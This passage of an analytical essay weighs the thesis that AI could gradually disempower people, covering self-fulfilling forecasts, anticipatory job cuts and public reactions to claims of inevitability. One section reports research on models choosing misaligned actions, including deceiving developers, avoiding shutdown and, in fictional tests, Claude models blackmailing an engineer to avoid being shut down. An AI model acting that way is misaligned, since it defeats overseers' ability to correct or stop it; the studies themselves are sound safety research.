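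The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *k*. People who expect machines to replace them may also stop training for skilled work, which would lower *k*. But the model shows that Jedlička needs to establish that resistance will be strong enough and early enough, not just that it will occur. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that people's power will decline faster than their opposition grows.

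Past revolts are an uncertain guide to this. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026), Kulveit criticises economists who assume that society will keep its basic structure once AI matches people, though he accepts that the assumption mostly worked for earlier technologies. A similar doubt applies to Jedlička's precedents, because farmers still needed labourers after the Swing Riots and textile mills still needed workers after installing power looms. If AI could do nearly all the work, strikes would lose much of their force.

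### The social singularity

The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that past experience no longer helps to predict the future. Jedlička argues that the social upheaval most writers expect to follow the singularity could come first. He calls this a "social singularity", a rupture that people cause by acting as if the technological one were already under way or inevitable. He counts only reactions strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it, which excludes ordinary protest or a delayed licence.

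For example, workers who expected to lose their jobs might call a general strike and force a government to close data centres before AI had replaced many of them. The prediction of a technological singularity would then be a self-defeating forecast, one that fails because people believed it and acted to prevent the outcome. The thesis of gradual disempowerment could defeat itself in the same way, and Kulveit and colleagues would presumably welcome that.

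The same expectation could also speed AI up. A government that believed the singularity was near might put its whole economy to work on reaching it first, and Jedlička says that people may accelerate the technology as well as constrain it. He also warns that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. His concept is therefore a reason to doubt smooth forecasts, but it does not show that people will stay in control.

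It is also hard to tell when a social singularity has happened, and observers may recognise one only in retrospect. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development, partly because they feared systems that did not exist yet. If Congress required a slowdown, one observer might call it a social singularity and another an ordinary safety law. Jedlička gives no threshold for deciding, and admits that the timing and character of such events are hard to predict.

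He concedes that the world might for a long time follow the scenario described by the people he criticises, before sudden unrest interrupts it. He also warns against survivorship bias, which here means trusting that societies will correct themselves because the ones we know about did. AI that is smarter than people could defeat the methods of correction that worked before.

### How competition can limit free choices

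In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a version of technological determinism that relies on military and economic competition, not on technology having a logic of its own. He argued that people may have real choices at a small scale while this competition limits the results at a large one. A village, a company or a kingdom can organise itself in many ways, but if it chooses one that makes it much weaker than its neighbours, it will sooner or later lose territory or customers, or copy the neighbours to avoid losing them. The survivors come to resemble one another, even if nobody wanted that result. The process works like natural selection, except that societies can also copy one another.

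Japan's history with guns shows both a country's freedom to restrict a technology and how foreign military power can limit that freedom. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns, who had ended the civil wars, restricted gun-making and most contact with Europe. With little fighting at home and no serious threat from abroad, Japanese weapons changed slowly for two hundred years. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and their commander demanded that Japan open its ports.

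Many of the rebels who overthrew the last shogun had wanted to expel the foreigners. After taking power in 1868, they adopted foreign methods instead. Within a decade they had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and ended the privileges of the samurai, the warrior class to which many of them belonged. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Unless we take into account the pressure from stronger rivals, it is hard to explain why these men dismantled their own class.

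China faced similar pressure and had lost a war to Britain in 1842, more than a decade before the American ships reached Japan. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan modernised its state in the Meiji period, which began in 1868, while Qing China failed to. They argue that states differ in their ability to adopt the best practices of others, and look for part of the explanation in what their elites believed. Competition did not force China to make the changes in time. A supporter of Dafoe could answer that China suffered heavily for failing to adapt, as the theory predicts, but a theory that covers both countries is little help in predicting what a particular government will do.

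The theory also fails where competition is weak or slow, as it was in Tokugawa Japan. States have rarely conquered and absorbed one another since 1945, so a country can now remain inefficient for decades without disappearing. The theory can also fail where rivals answer to a common authority. A factory owner who stops employing children may lose business to one who continues, but a law against child labour removes that disadvantage. National governments can pass such laws for companies within their borders, but no authority stands over the governments themselves. Competition also doesn't determine the outcome when several arrangements are equally competitive. It pushed Japan towards a modern army, but it did not decide whether the country would be a monarchy or a republic.

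The important question for gradual disempowerment is whether human influence is itself a competitive disadvantage. Taking people out of a factory may make it more efficient, but taking away their votes or their share of the profits wouldn't necessarily make the country stronger. Suppose keeping everyone comfortable costs half of today's output. If automation multiplied output by ten and the cost stayed the same, it would take only a twentieth of the new output. A rival that spent nothing on its people could invest that twentieth in growth or weapons, but its advantage would be much smaller than it would be today.

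Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a state may be rich enough to be generous but have no reason to be. This is probably their best answer, though it relies on institutions' motives to look after people weakening, and much less on the claim that competitors displace those who hold back. A rich automated state might neglect its people without any rival forcing it to. In that case the determinism of Dafoe's theory would not apply, and a constitution that kept power with citizens might protect them for a long time.

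The gradual disempowerment argument is determinist in a limited sense. Kulveit and colleagues largely assume that AI will keep improving and ask how that would affect institutions. Their explanation of what happens next depends on competition and on institutions' need for people, both of which laws can change. Their claim that those who resist will eventually be displaced goes further than the argument supports, because it leaves out the possibility of rules that bind all competitors.

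### No "concrete plausible plan"

Kulveit and colleagues do not treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable, though a reader could take their statement that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it that way. They propose limits on what AI may decide without human oversight, and taxes on AI revenue to support people. They would have no reason to propose either if they thought the outcome was fixed.

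The statement was probably close to the truth about the state of research. It is much weaker evidence that the problem has no solution, because few people had tried to find one. Kulveit guessed in February 2025 that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. When chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, nobody had a plan for removing them from the world economy. Governments agreed on one in Montreal thirteen years later. That problem was easier, since manufacturers could develop substitutes and only a few industries had to change, but it shows that not having a plan at the start is little evidence that none can be found.

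The statement also works as a call for help. The conference version includes a request for technical research and for governance that addresses the gradual loss of influence. Researchers concerned with the thesis then held workshops on life after AGI in July and December 2025. They published a lecture by one of the speakers, the economist Anton Korinek, as *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

Other writers have made the thesis sound more certain. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treats gradual disempowerment as the "baseline scenario" even if developers succeed in making AI obey its users, and considers humans unlikely to survive it for long. A baseline is still conditional, since it describes what happens if nothing intervenes. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further, arguing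 that institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck "rationally optimize it away", and that people lose the knowledge and standing they would need to challenge a machine's decision, until they can no longer do so.

Jedlička's criticism fits Sahoo's version better than the original. People who no longer practise a skill do lose it, and this would make AI harder to supervise. But a government that notices the loss can pay for training, reserve some decisions for people or require officials to work without AI for part of the year. To show that resistance becomes impossible, Sahoo would need evidence that the loss goes unnoticed until nobody is left to teach the skill.

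*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, is one attempt at the missing plan. It proposes protecting the world against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise control of the technology. The next step is to spread AI widely, first as tools that make people more capable and later as systems that serve individual users. It also proposes making institutions more democratic, so that they keep serving people's needs as their incentives change. Whether this is plausible depends largely on the order of events, because governments have the most reason to give citizens more control over them while they still need those citizens' work.

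## How a forecast of lost human influence could make itself true

Kulveit and colleagues hope that people who take their warning seriously will act to keep control of their institutions. Some might instead conclude that human skills will soon be worthless, stop paying for anyone to learn them, and so help bring about the future they expect.

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, used a story about a bank to explain how a forecast can make itself true. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Like any bank, it has lent out some of their money and cannot repay everyone at once. Each depositor hurries to withdraw his savings before the others do, and within two days the bank fails. Without the rumour, the bank would have survived for years, but the people who spread the rumour can now cite the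 failure as proof that they were right. Merton called this a "reign of error". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, points out that his bank was fictitious. Many real American banks did fail during runs in the 1930s, however.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy covers only beliefs that are false at first. The forecast that people will lose influence is harder to classify, because nobody knows what would happen if no one had made it. A more useful question is whether believing the forecast makes it more likely to come true. In a footnote, Merton called a self-defeating forecast a "suicidal prophecy".

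### A hundred firms and one forecast

Suppose 100 firms each decide whether to train junior staff. Thirty always do and thirty never do. The other forty train juniors if they expect at least half of all firms to do so, because a firm that trains people while its rivals don't may lose them to a rival that pays slightly more.

If a respected institute forecasts that 70 firms will train juniors and everyone believes it, the forty join in and the forecast comes true. If the institute instead forecasts 30, the forty hold back and that forecast comes true as well.

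| | Forecast of 70 | Forecast of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Forty firms act on the forecast | 70 train | 30 train |
| Without those forty firms | 30 train | 30 train |
| The government subsidises training if the forecast is below 50 | 70 train | 70 train |

In the second row, all the firms have already made up their minds, so the forecast has no effect. In the third row, the gloomy forecast triggers a subsidy large enough to persuade the forty to train juniors whatever the others do, so the forecast makes itself false.

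The institute does not have to convince all forty firms for its forecast to come true. Suppose all forty were training juniors before the gloomy forecast came out. If 15 of them believe it and stop, 55 firms still train juniors, so the 15 see that the forecast was wrong and start again the next year. If 25 believe it and stop, only 45 firms are left, fewer than half. The other 15 of the forty then stop as well, and the forecast comes true.

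Merton doubted that education alone could break such cycles and put more faith in changing institutions. By his figures, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits, the average was 28. The economic recovery and the earlier collapse of weak banks must explain some of that fall, but depositors who know their savings are safe have no reason to join a run, even if they believe the rumour. A levy on all firms, paid back to those that trained juniors, could work in a similar way. The forty firms would no longer need to guess what the others would do, and forecasters could publish bad news without making it worse.

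### Giving up on human skills too early

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in the economy, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend money on training for it and more reason to spend money on AI. Spending can shift away from human skills "even before automation is fully realized", and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely.

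Suppose a firm spends €60,000 to train an accountant. The training brings in €150,000 if the firm still needs accountants five years later, and nothing if AI does the work by then. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance of AI taking over, it expects to get €75,000 back, so it pays for the training. If a new forecast raises its estimate to 70%, the expected return falls to €45,000 and the firm stops training accountants, although AI has not yet replaced any.

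Suppose a firm stops training accountants because of a forecast that AI will do their work within five years. If AI can do the accounts well by then, the forecast was right and the firm has saved money. If AI improves less than expected and most other firms have also stopped training, there will be few young accountants to hire, so the firm may have to use AI even though a good accountant would have done the work better. The forecast would then come true for jobs even though it was wrong about the technology. It could also come true for human influence, because people who have never learned accounting cannot easily check an AI system's accounts or bargain over work they are unable to do.

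Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people's interpretations of AI affect what happens. Their passage on disinvestment does include this, but it fits his other complaint, that they consider only feedback that makes matters worse. A shortage of accountants would also raise accountants' pay, which would attract students back to the profession. Whether that happens in time depends on how long the training takes and whether anyone is left to teach it.

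### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

Many executives say they have already cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, reported on a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, reports that in anticipation of AI, 39% of the executives had made small or moderate cuts, another 29% were hiring fewer people and 21% had made large cuts. Tom's Hardware reported that only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

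Other surveys give a different picture. Fortune (2025) reported in October on a Goldman Sachs survey of the bank's own bankers about their clients. Only 11% of companies were linking layoffs to AI, though the share was 31% in technology, media and communications. This survey and the December one were only about two months apart, so the gap probably reflects differences in the questions and respondents more than any change in behaviour. A later report by Davenport and Srinivasan found that 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, according to HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. That figure almost exactly equals the total for the three groups in the December survey, so it may be the same result restated.

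An executive might attribute a layoff to AI for any of three reasons, and they lead to different outcomes if the technology disappoints.

| Reason for the cut | Who does the work afterwards | If AI then improves less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the job | AI | The firm has little reason to rehire |
| The firm expects AI to do the job soon | The remaining staff, or nobody | The firm tries to rehire and may find that skilled people have left the field |
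| The firm needs to save money and blames AI | The remaining staff, or nobody | Hiring recovers when sales do |

Only the second is anticipatory disinvestment. The third may be common, since investors would rather hear about new technology than about falling sales. Tom's Hardware reported accusations that firms were exaggerating AI's role for this reason.

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of finance chiefs in which companies believed they were getting larger productivity gains from AI than their financial results showed. AI has improved a great deal since then, and some firms that cut jobs early may now have systems that can do the work. Those firms would then have been right about what AI would become able to do, but this would not show that their job cuts helped to make it more capable.

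Surveys of expectations may also influence the people who read them. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reported a poll by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to cause at least some job cuts within two years. Executives like those at the forty firms, who are unsure whether to keep training juniors, learn from such a figure that nearly all their peers expect cuts.

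Cuts based on a forecast can also prevent the gains that managers hoped for. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) published an article by a researcher whose team had analysed millions of employee reviews of companies, along with the companies' financial results and announcements of layoffs and AI investments. Layoffs made in the name of AI soured employees' attitudes to the technology, and those attitudes were among the strongest predictors of whether a firm that used AI became more productive. In that case, acting on the forecast of higher productivity prevents it from coming true, but the people who lost their jobs are still out of work. The firm can hire again when it sees the results, unless the graduates it turned away have since trained for something else.

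### Junior jobs and choice of studies

Entry-level jobs matter most for this argument because people learn to do senior jobs by starting in them. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. About 31% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, and 5.5% expected AI to increase it. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want additional experienced staff to supervise the AI, but managers expected to hire fewer experienced staff too, though with a smaller drop than for entry-level staff.

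The managers distinguished between kinds of work rather than simply repeating a general prediction about AI. In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany asked them to imagine that their firm had a lasting need for extra capacity. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, and the rest read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. Most of the managers used AI at least several times a week, so their expectations probably reflected some experience of what it could do.

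Researchers disagree about whether AI has already reduced young people's employment. Rost and Stephany cite an American study which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, with no similar gap for experienced workers. But other researchers found a weaker link after accounting for remote work, and in Germany the recession seems to explain more of the decline. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. Even if researchers agreed that AI had caused a decline, they would still need to find out whether employers were responding to what AI could already do or to what they expected it to do later.

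An experiment can separate the effect of a belief from the effect of the technology. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and kept 1,736 responses. They showed a randomly chosen majority of respondents official estimates of the share of work in their field that computers could already do. The estimates were 100% of tax clerks' core tasks and 62% of tax advisers' core tasks. Nearly all respondents had guessed lower. Those who saw the figures for every occupation raised their estimates for clerks by about 13 percentage points.

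The information did not change the firms' average hiring or dismissal plans, or the number of vacancies they advertised. They became more likely to plan further training, expected higher profits and were more open to using AI. Firms that already used AI regularly planned fewer dismissals but also less hiring, a possible sign of caution.

This is the best evidence against anticipatory disinvestment, but it comes from a trade that had been short of clerks for years, and it predates the much more capable models of 2026. The respondents also learned about the technology in private, without learning what other firms intended to do, so firms like the forty in the example had no new reason to expect their rivals to stop training. A public announcement that most of the profession was about to stop training might have had a much larger effect.

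There is less evidence about students and workers. Enrolment in computer science fell at American universities in the autumn of 2025, after years of growth. But technology companies had already been hiring fewer graduates, so students may have been reacting more to the job market than to predictions about AI. Brüll and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, German workers who learned how automatable their jobs were changed their training plans. In another, similar information increased support for redistribution but had little effect on whether people intended to retrain. Choosing a safer occupation also does not mean giving up on learning, and a student who leaves accounting for nursing may lose no influence.

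### Models that read about dangerous AI

Forecasts about AI could also influence AI systems. Language models first learn to predict text, much of it from the internet, during pretraining. During post-training, developers then train them to be useful and safe. The pretraining text includes novels, news and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that has learned to expect such behaviour from an AI, and is then told that it is an AI, might behave that way itself.

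This is more relevant to forecasts that AI will turn against people than to the gradual disempowerment thesis, which does not depend on AI disobeying its owners. But an AI system that deceived its supervisors would make losing control more likely in either case.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch on different text. Each had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked words to remove most discussion of AI. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly and well, respectively, in risky situations.

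The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effects spread to unfamiliar cases. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

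| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AI had a large effect, including on the held-back scenarios. The effect of stories about bad AI was small and did not extend to those scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on stories about good AI kept most of its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

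The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse comes mainly from the second row. But the filter removed favourable and neutral discussion along with the warnings, so the result does not show that the warnings caused the effect. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not afford to repeat the training runs, and that choosing between two written options is a crude test of how a model would act in real tasks.

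OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a partial replication from March 2026 on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and gave a third no extra documents. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On the original scenarios, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In most tests based on realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad stories did about equally well, and in tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. Because the extra documents came after pretraining, the experiment does not rule out a stronger effect from text introduced earlier in training.

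Researchers at Anthropic had more success with a different set of documents. In fictional tests, its Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that post-training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. When the researchers added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although they had not written the stories to be about blackmail. OpenAI's own blackmail test also gave an unusual result for that company, since the copy trained on good stories did better than the one trained on bad stories.

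Good stories might improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the problem, so an improvement does not prove that stories about evil AI caused it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quoted Anthropic as saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil. In October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected an article that had treated science fiction as a proven cause.

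Some readers have told forecasters to stop writing about dangerous AI in case they make it real. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training matters much more than pretraining and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The second point is convincing about a single scenario but not about the whole literature on AI, since every writer could say the same. The project's best argument is that if such text turns out to matter, developers can remove some of it or add better examples, which is much easier than persuading the whole world to stop discussing the danger. The experiments so far support adding good examples more than removing bad ones.

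### Accurate or self-fulfilling

If people do lose influence after many experts predicted it, the experts may have caused it or may simply have been right. Their record of accuracy cannot show which. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

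Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the figure was already $100 billion in July. To find out whether forecasts of rapid growth influenced this result, a researcher would need to know what revenue would have been if nobody had published them.

| Revenue if nobody had published the forecasts | Effect of the forecasts |
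|---|---|
| $100 billion | None |
| $60 billion | They added $40 billion, for example by attracting investors and customers |
| $130 billion | They took away $30 billion, for example by alarming regulators |

The amounts in the table are invented, but in all three cases Todd would have seen the same forecast and the same result. A forecast can therefore strongly affect events and still be too low. A warning that people heeded would count as a mistake, even if it had prevented a disaster. The company leaders' results are also ambiguous, because the leaders know more than outsiders about what their laboratories are building and can spend billions of dollars to make their predictions come true.

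Merton could call the rumour about his imaginary bank false because he had specified that the bank was solvent. He also gave a real example of how a comparison can expose a self-fulfilling belief. White trade unionists in the United States had kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, those workers virtually stopped breaking strikes, which suggested that exclusion had caused the behaviour used to justify it. A similar test for AI would compare places where the technology is equally capable but people expect different things from it.

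Researchers could do this by assigning forecasts at random to towns, rather than to individual firms as in the German experiment. In some towns every employer would receive a forecast that AI will soon do most junior work, in others only one in ten would, and in the rest none would. If employers in all the towns had access to the same AI but training fell sharply only where every employer had received the forecast, the forecast would have caused the fall. Employers would probably have been reacting to what they expected each other to do. The study would have to run for years to show whether the resulting shortage of trained people led firms to use more AI.

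Researchers could test this theory without deliberately damaging young people's prospects, which would be wrong. In a group of towns where most employers still train juniors but wrongly believe that others have stopped, they could publish the true share of employers who train juniors in half of the towns. If employers there then took on more juniors than those in the other towns, their false belief about one another must have been reducing their hiring.

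## Whether people told that AI is unstoppable give up or resist

Forecasts about AI reach voters and workers as well as employers. Psychologists have two well-established but opposing theories about how people respond when something unwelcome seems to be coming. People may persuade themselves that it is not so bad, in which case calling AI inevitable weakens the opposition that might have proved the claim wrong. Or they may resist, in which case the claim creates opposition.

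### Learning to like what is coming

Rationalisation is the tendency to judge an outcome more favourably because it seems hard to avoid. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes two studies of it. Before the 2000 American presidential election, the researchers surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans. They varied how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore seemed to win, and asked how desirable each victory would be. In the second study, 203 students rated a rise or cut in tuition fees that had a low, medium or high chance of happening. When people had a stake in the result, they liked an outcome more as it became more likely, even if it went against their interests.

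Earlier researchers found that people tend to prefer the candidate they expect to win, but this could have been wishful thinking, since people also expect what they want. Kay and colleagues changed the odds themselves, so they could show that expectations affect preferences. The same problem arises with AI, where enthusiasts may expect rapid change partly because they want it.

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than those surveyed a week earlier. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers recalled having smoked less there than they had previously reported. Americans' attitudes to Donald Trump's first presidency improved within three days of his inauguration. According to the Association for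 Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate.

In all three of Laurin's cases, people already knew what was coming, yet their attitudes shifted further once it happened. People may therefore accept AI they already work with more readily than AI they have only heard predicted. Two of the cases were legal restrictions, so people might also rationalise a strict AI law.

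### Pushing back when there is a way out

Reactance is the motive to win back a freedom that seems under threat. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, asked why people defy restrictions in some experiments and accept them in others. They suspected that the response depends on whether the restriction seems absolute.

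In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those told it was only probable viewed them less favourably. Among frequent drivers, the two effects were almost equal in size (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

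In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who thought an American ban was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them, while those who thought it was only likely said it mattered more, whether the chance of officials rejecting the ban was reasonable or very small. The Indian ban had neither effect.

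These experiments were small, with about 25 students per group in the first and 32 people per group in the second, and several results were close to the threshold for statistical significance. Findings like these often fail to replicate. A large collaboration that repeated 100 psychology studies reported in 2015 that fewer than 40 had produced a significant result again. The 2012 results also do not fit well with those of Kay and colleagues, who found that people liked outcomes more as they became more likely. In the phone experiment, a very likely ban made people defiant, and only a certain one made them accept it. This may be because a phone ban takes away a freedom, while an election result or a higher fee mostly does not.

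### What this predicts for claims about AI

If the 2012 findings apply to AI, a small change in wording could reverse the effect of a forecast.

| What an office worker hears | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| AI will take over your job whatever anyone decides | The worker starts to see the change as acceptable |
| AI will almost certainly take over your job, though Congress could still prevent it | The worker values the job more and opposes the change |
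| AI will certainly take over the same job in another country | The worker hardly reacts |

Telling people that AI will advance whatever they do would then calm them, while telling them that its advance depends on human choices would rouse them. When AI company leaders and employees called for a slower pace in 2026, they told the public that a slowdown might be possible, which on this view should have encouraged resistance.

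The prediction depends on listeners believing the claim. A student told that a law will take effect has little reason to doubt it, but a worker who distrusts AI companies may think they call AI "inevitable" to sell it. Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when the restrictions are certain to happen, and losing an occupation could be one of them.

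People can also give up without coming to like what they expect. A worker may think automation is dreadful and still skip the union meeting because it seems pointless. The 2012 experiments measured attitudes, not actions, so they could not detect this kind of resignation. Such resignation would help a forecast come true as much as approval would.

Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare. People may therefore resist AI less when it arrives in a routine software update than when a chief executive announces it as a revolution.

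### Experiments on talk about AI

No published experiment appears to have compared people told that AI's social effects are unavoidable with people told that the effects can be avoided, but several have tested related messages.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. Together, the forecasts modestly raised worry about job losses, but only the 2060 forecast did so significantly by itself, perhaps because it seemed more credible. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining or a universal basic income. Because all three forecasts presented AI's arrival as a matter of time, the experiment shows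 how people respond to urgency but provides little evidence of how they respond to inevitability.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave each of 2,142 American adults a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one or none. The positive message described energy savings in buildings, and the negative one described AI's electricity use. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the table shows how far each message moved the average answer.

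| | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Support for regulation moved only about a fifth as far as beliefs did. The negative message's effect on regulation was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, but would narrowly have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Support for subsidies rose much more after the positive message, probably because the message praised the same kind of technology the subsidies would pay for.

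For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, measuring willingness to act as well as opinion. Some respondents read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of automation and AI. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject.

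| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The optimistic statement most resembles what governments and companies say about AI, and it made people slightly less likely to want intervention or to act. The balanced statement made them want more from politicians and do less themselves. The invented politician's promise to protect workers may have reassured them, but the pessimistic politician made the same promise. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which fits the results for two of their three statements. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

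*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) recommends explaining that people choose an AI system's data, design it and decide how to use its results, which is close to the opposite of claiming that AI is inevitable. The institute tested this explanation in survey experiments, which involved 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023 (FrameWorks Institute, *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). It made people less likely to think that AI can function without humans. In focus groups, a simple definition of AI and a reminder that it isn't conscious led people who had feared a takeover to describe AI as something humans can control.

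Some of this reassurance is out of date. The definition presents AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, but companies now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision. Campaigners who want people to feel able to influence AI would do better to admit how capable it is and explain which decisions people still control, such as whether a hospital buys it.

Few studies have directly tested the effects of race rhetoric, either. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment within Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2,000 American adults (*Artificial intelligence*, 2019). Some participants read an official's argument for staying ahead of China, and others read a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering support for more American investment in military AI by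 27%. But every participant had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show how believing in a race affects people.

### The missing experiment

To test inevitability claims, researchers would have to keep the forecast about AI's capabilities the same and vary only how much choice people seem to have. All participants could read that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030. Some would also read that companies will replace most office staff whatever governments do. Others would read that companies will almost certainly replace them, but that Congress could still limit this. A comparison group would read only the forecast. As in the phone experiment, half of the participants could read about another country.

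The researchers would need to measure more than attitudes, because rationalisation and resignation both lead people to do less.

| Response | Opinion of the change | Belief that action could work | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Improves | Falls | Falls |
| Resignation | Stays the same or worsens | Falls | Falls |
| Reactance | Worsens | Stays the same or rises | Rises |
| Disbelief | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

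The study should measure actions that require people to give something up, such as donating part of their survey payment to a campaign. It would also need about 4,300 people in each group, more than Battiston and colleagues had in any of theirs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in willingness to act from 45% to 42%.

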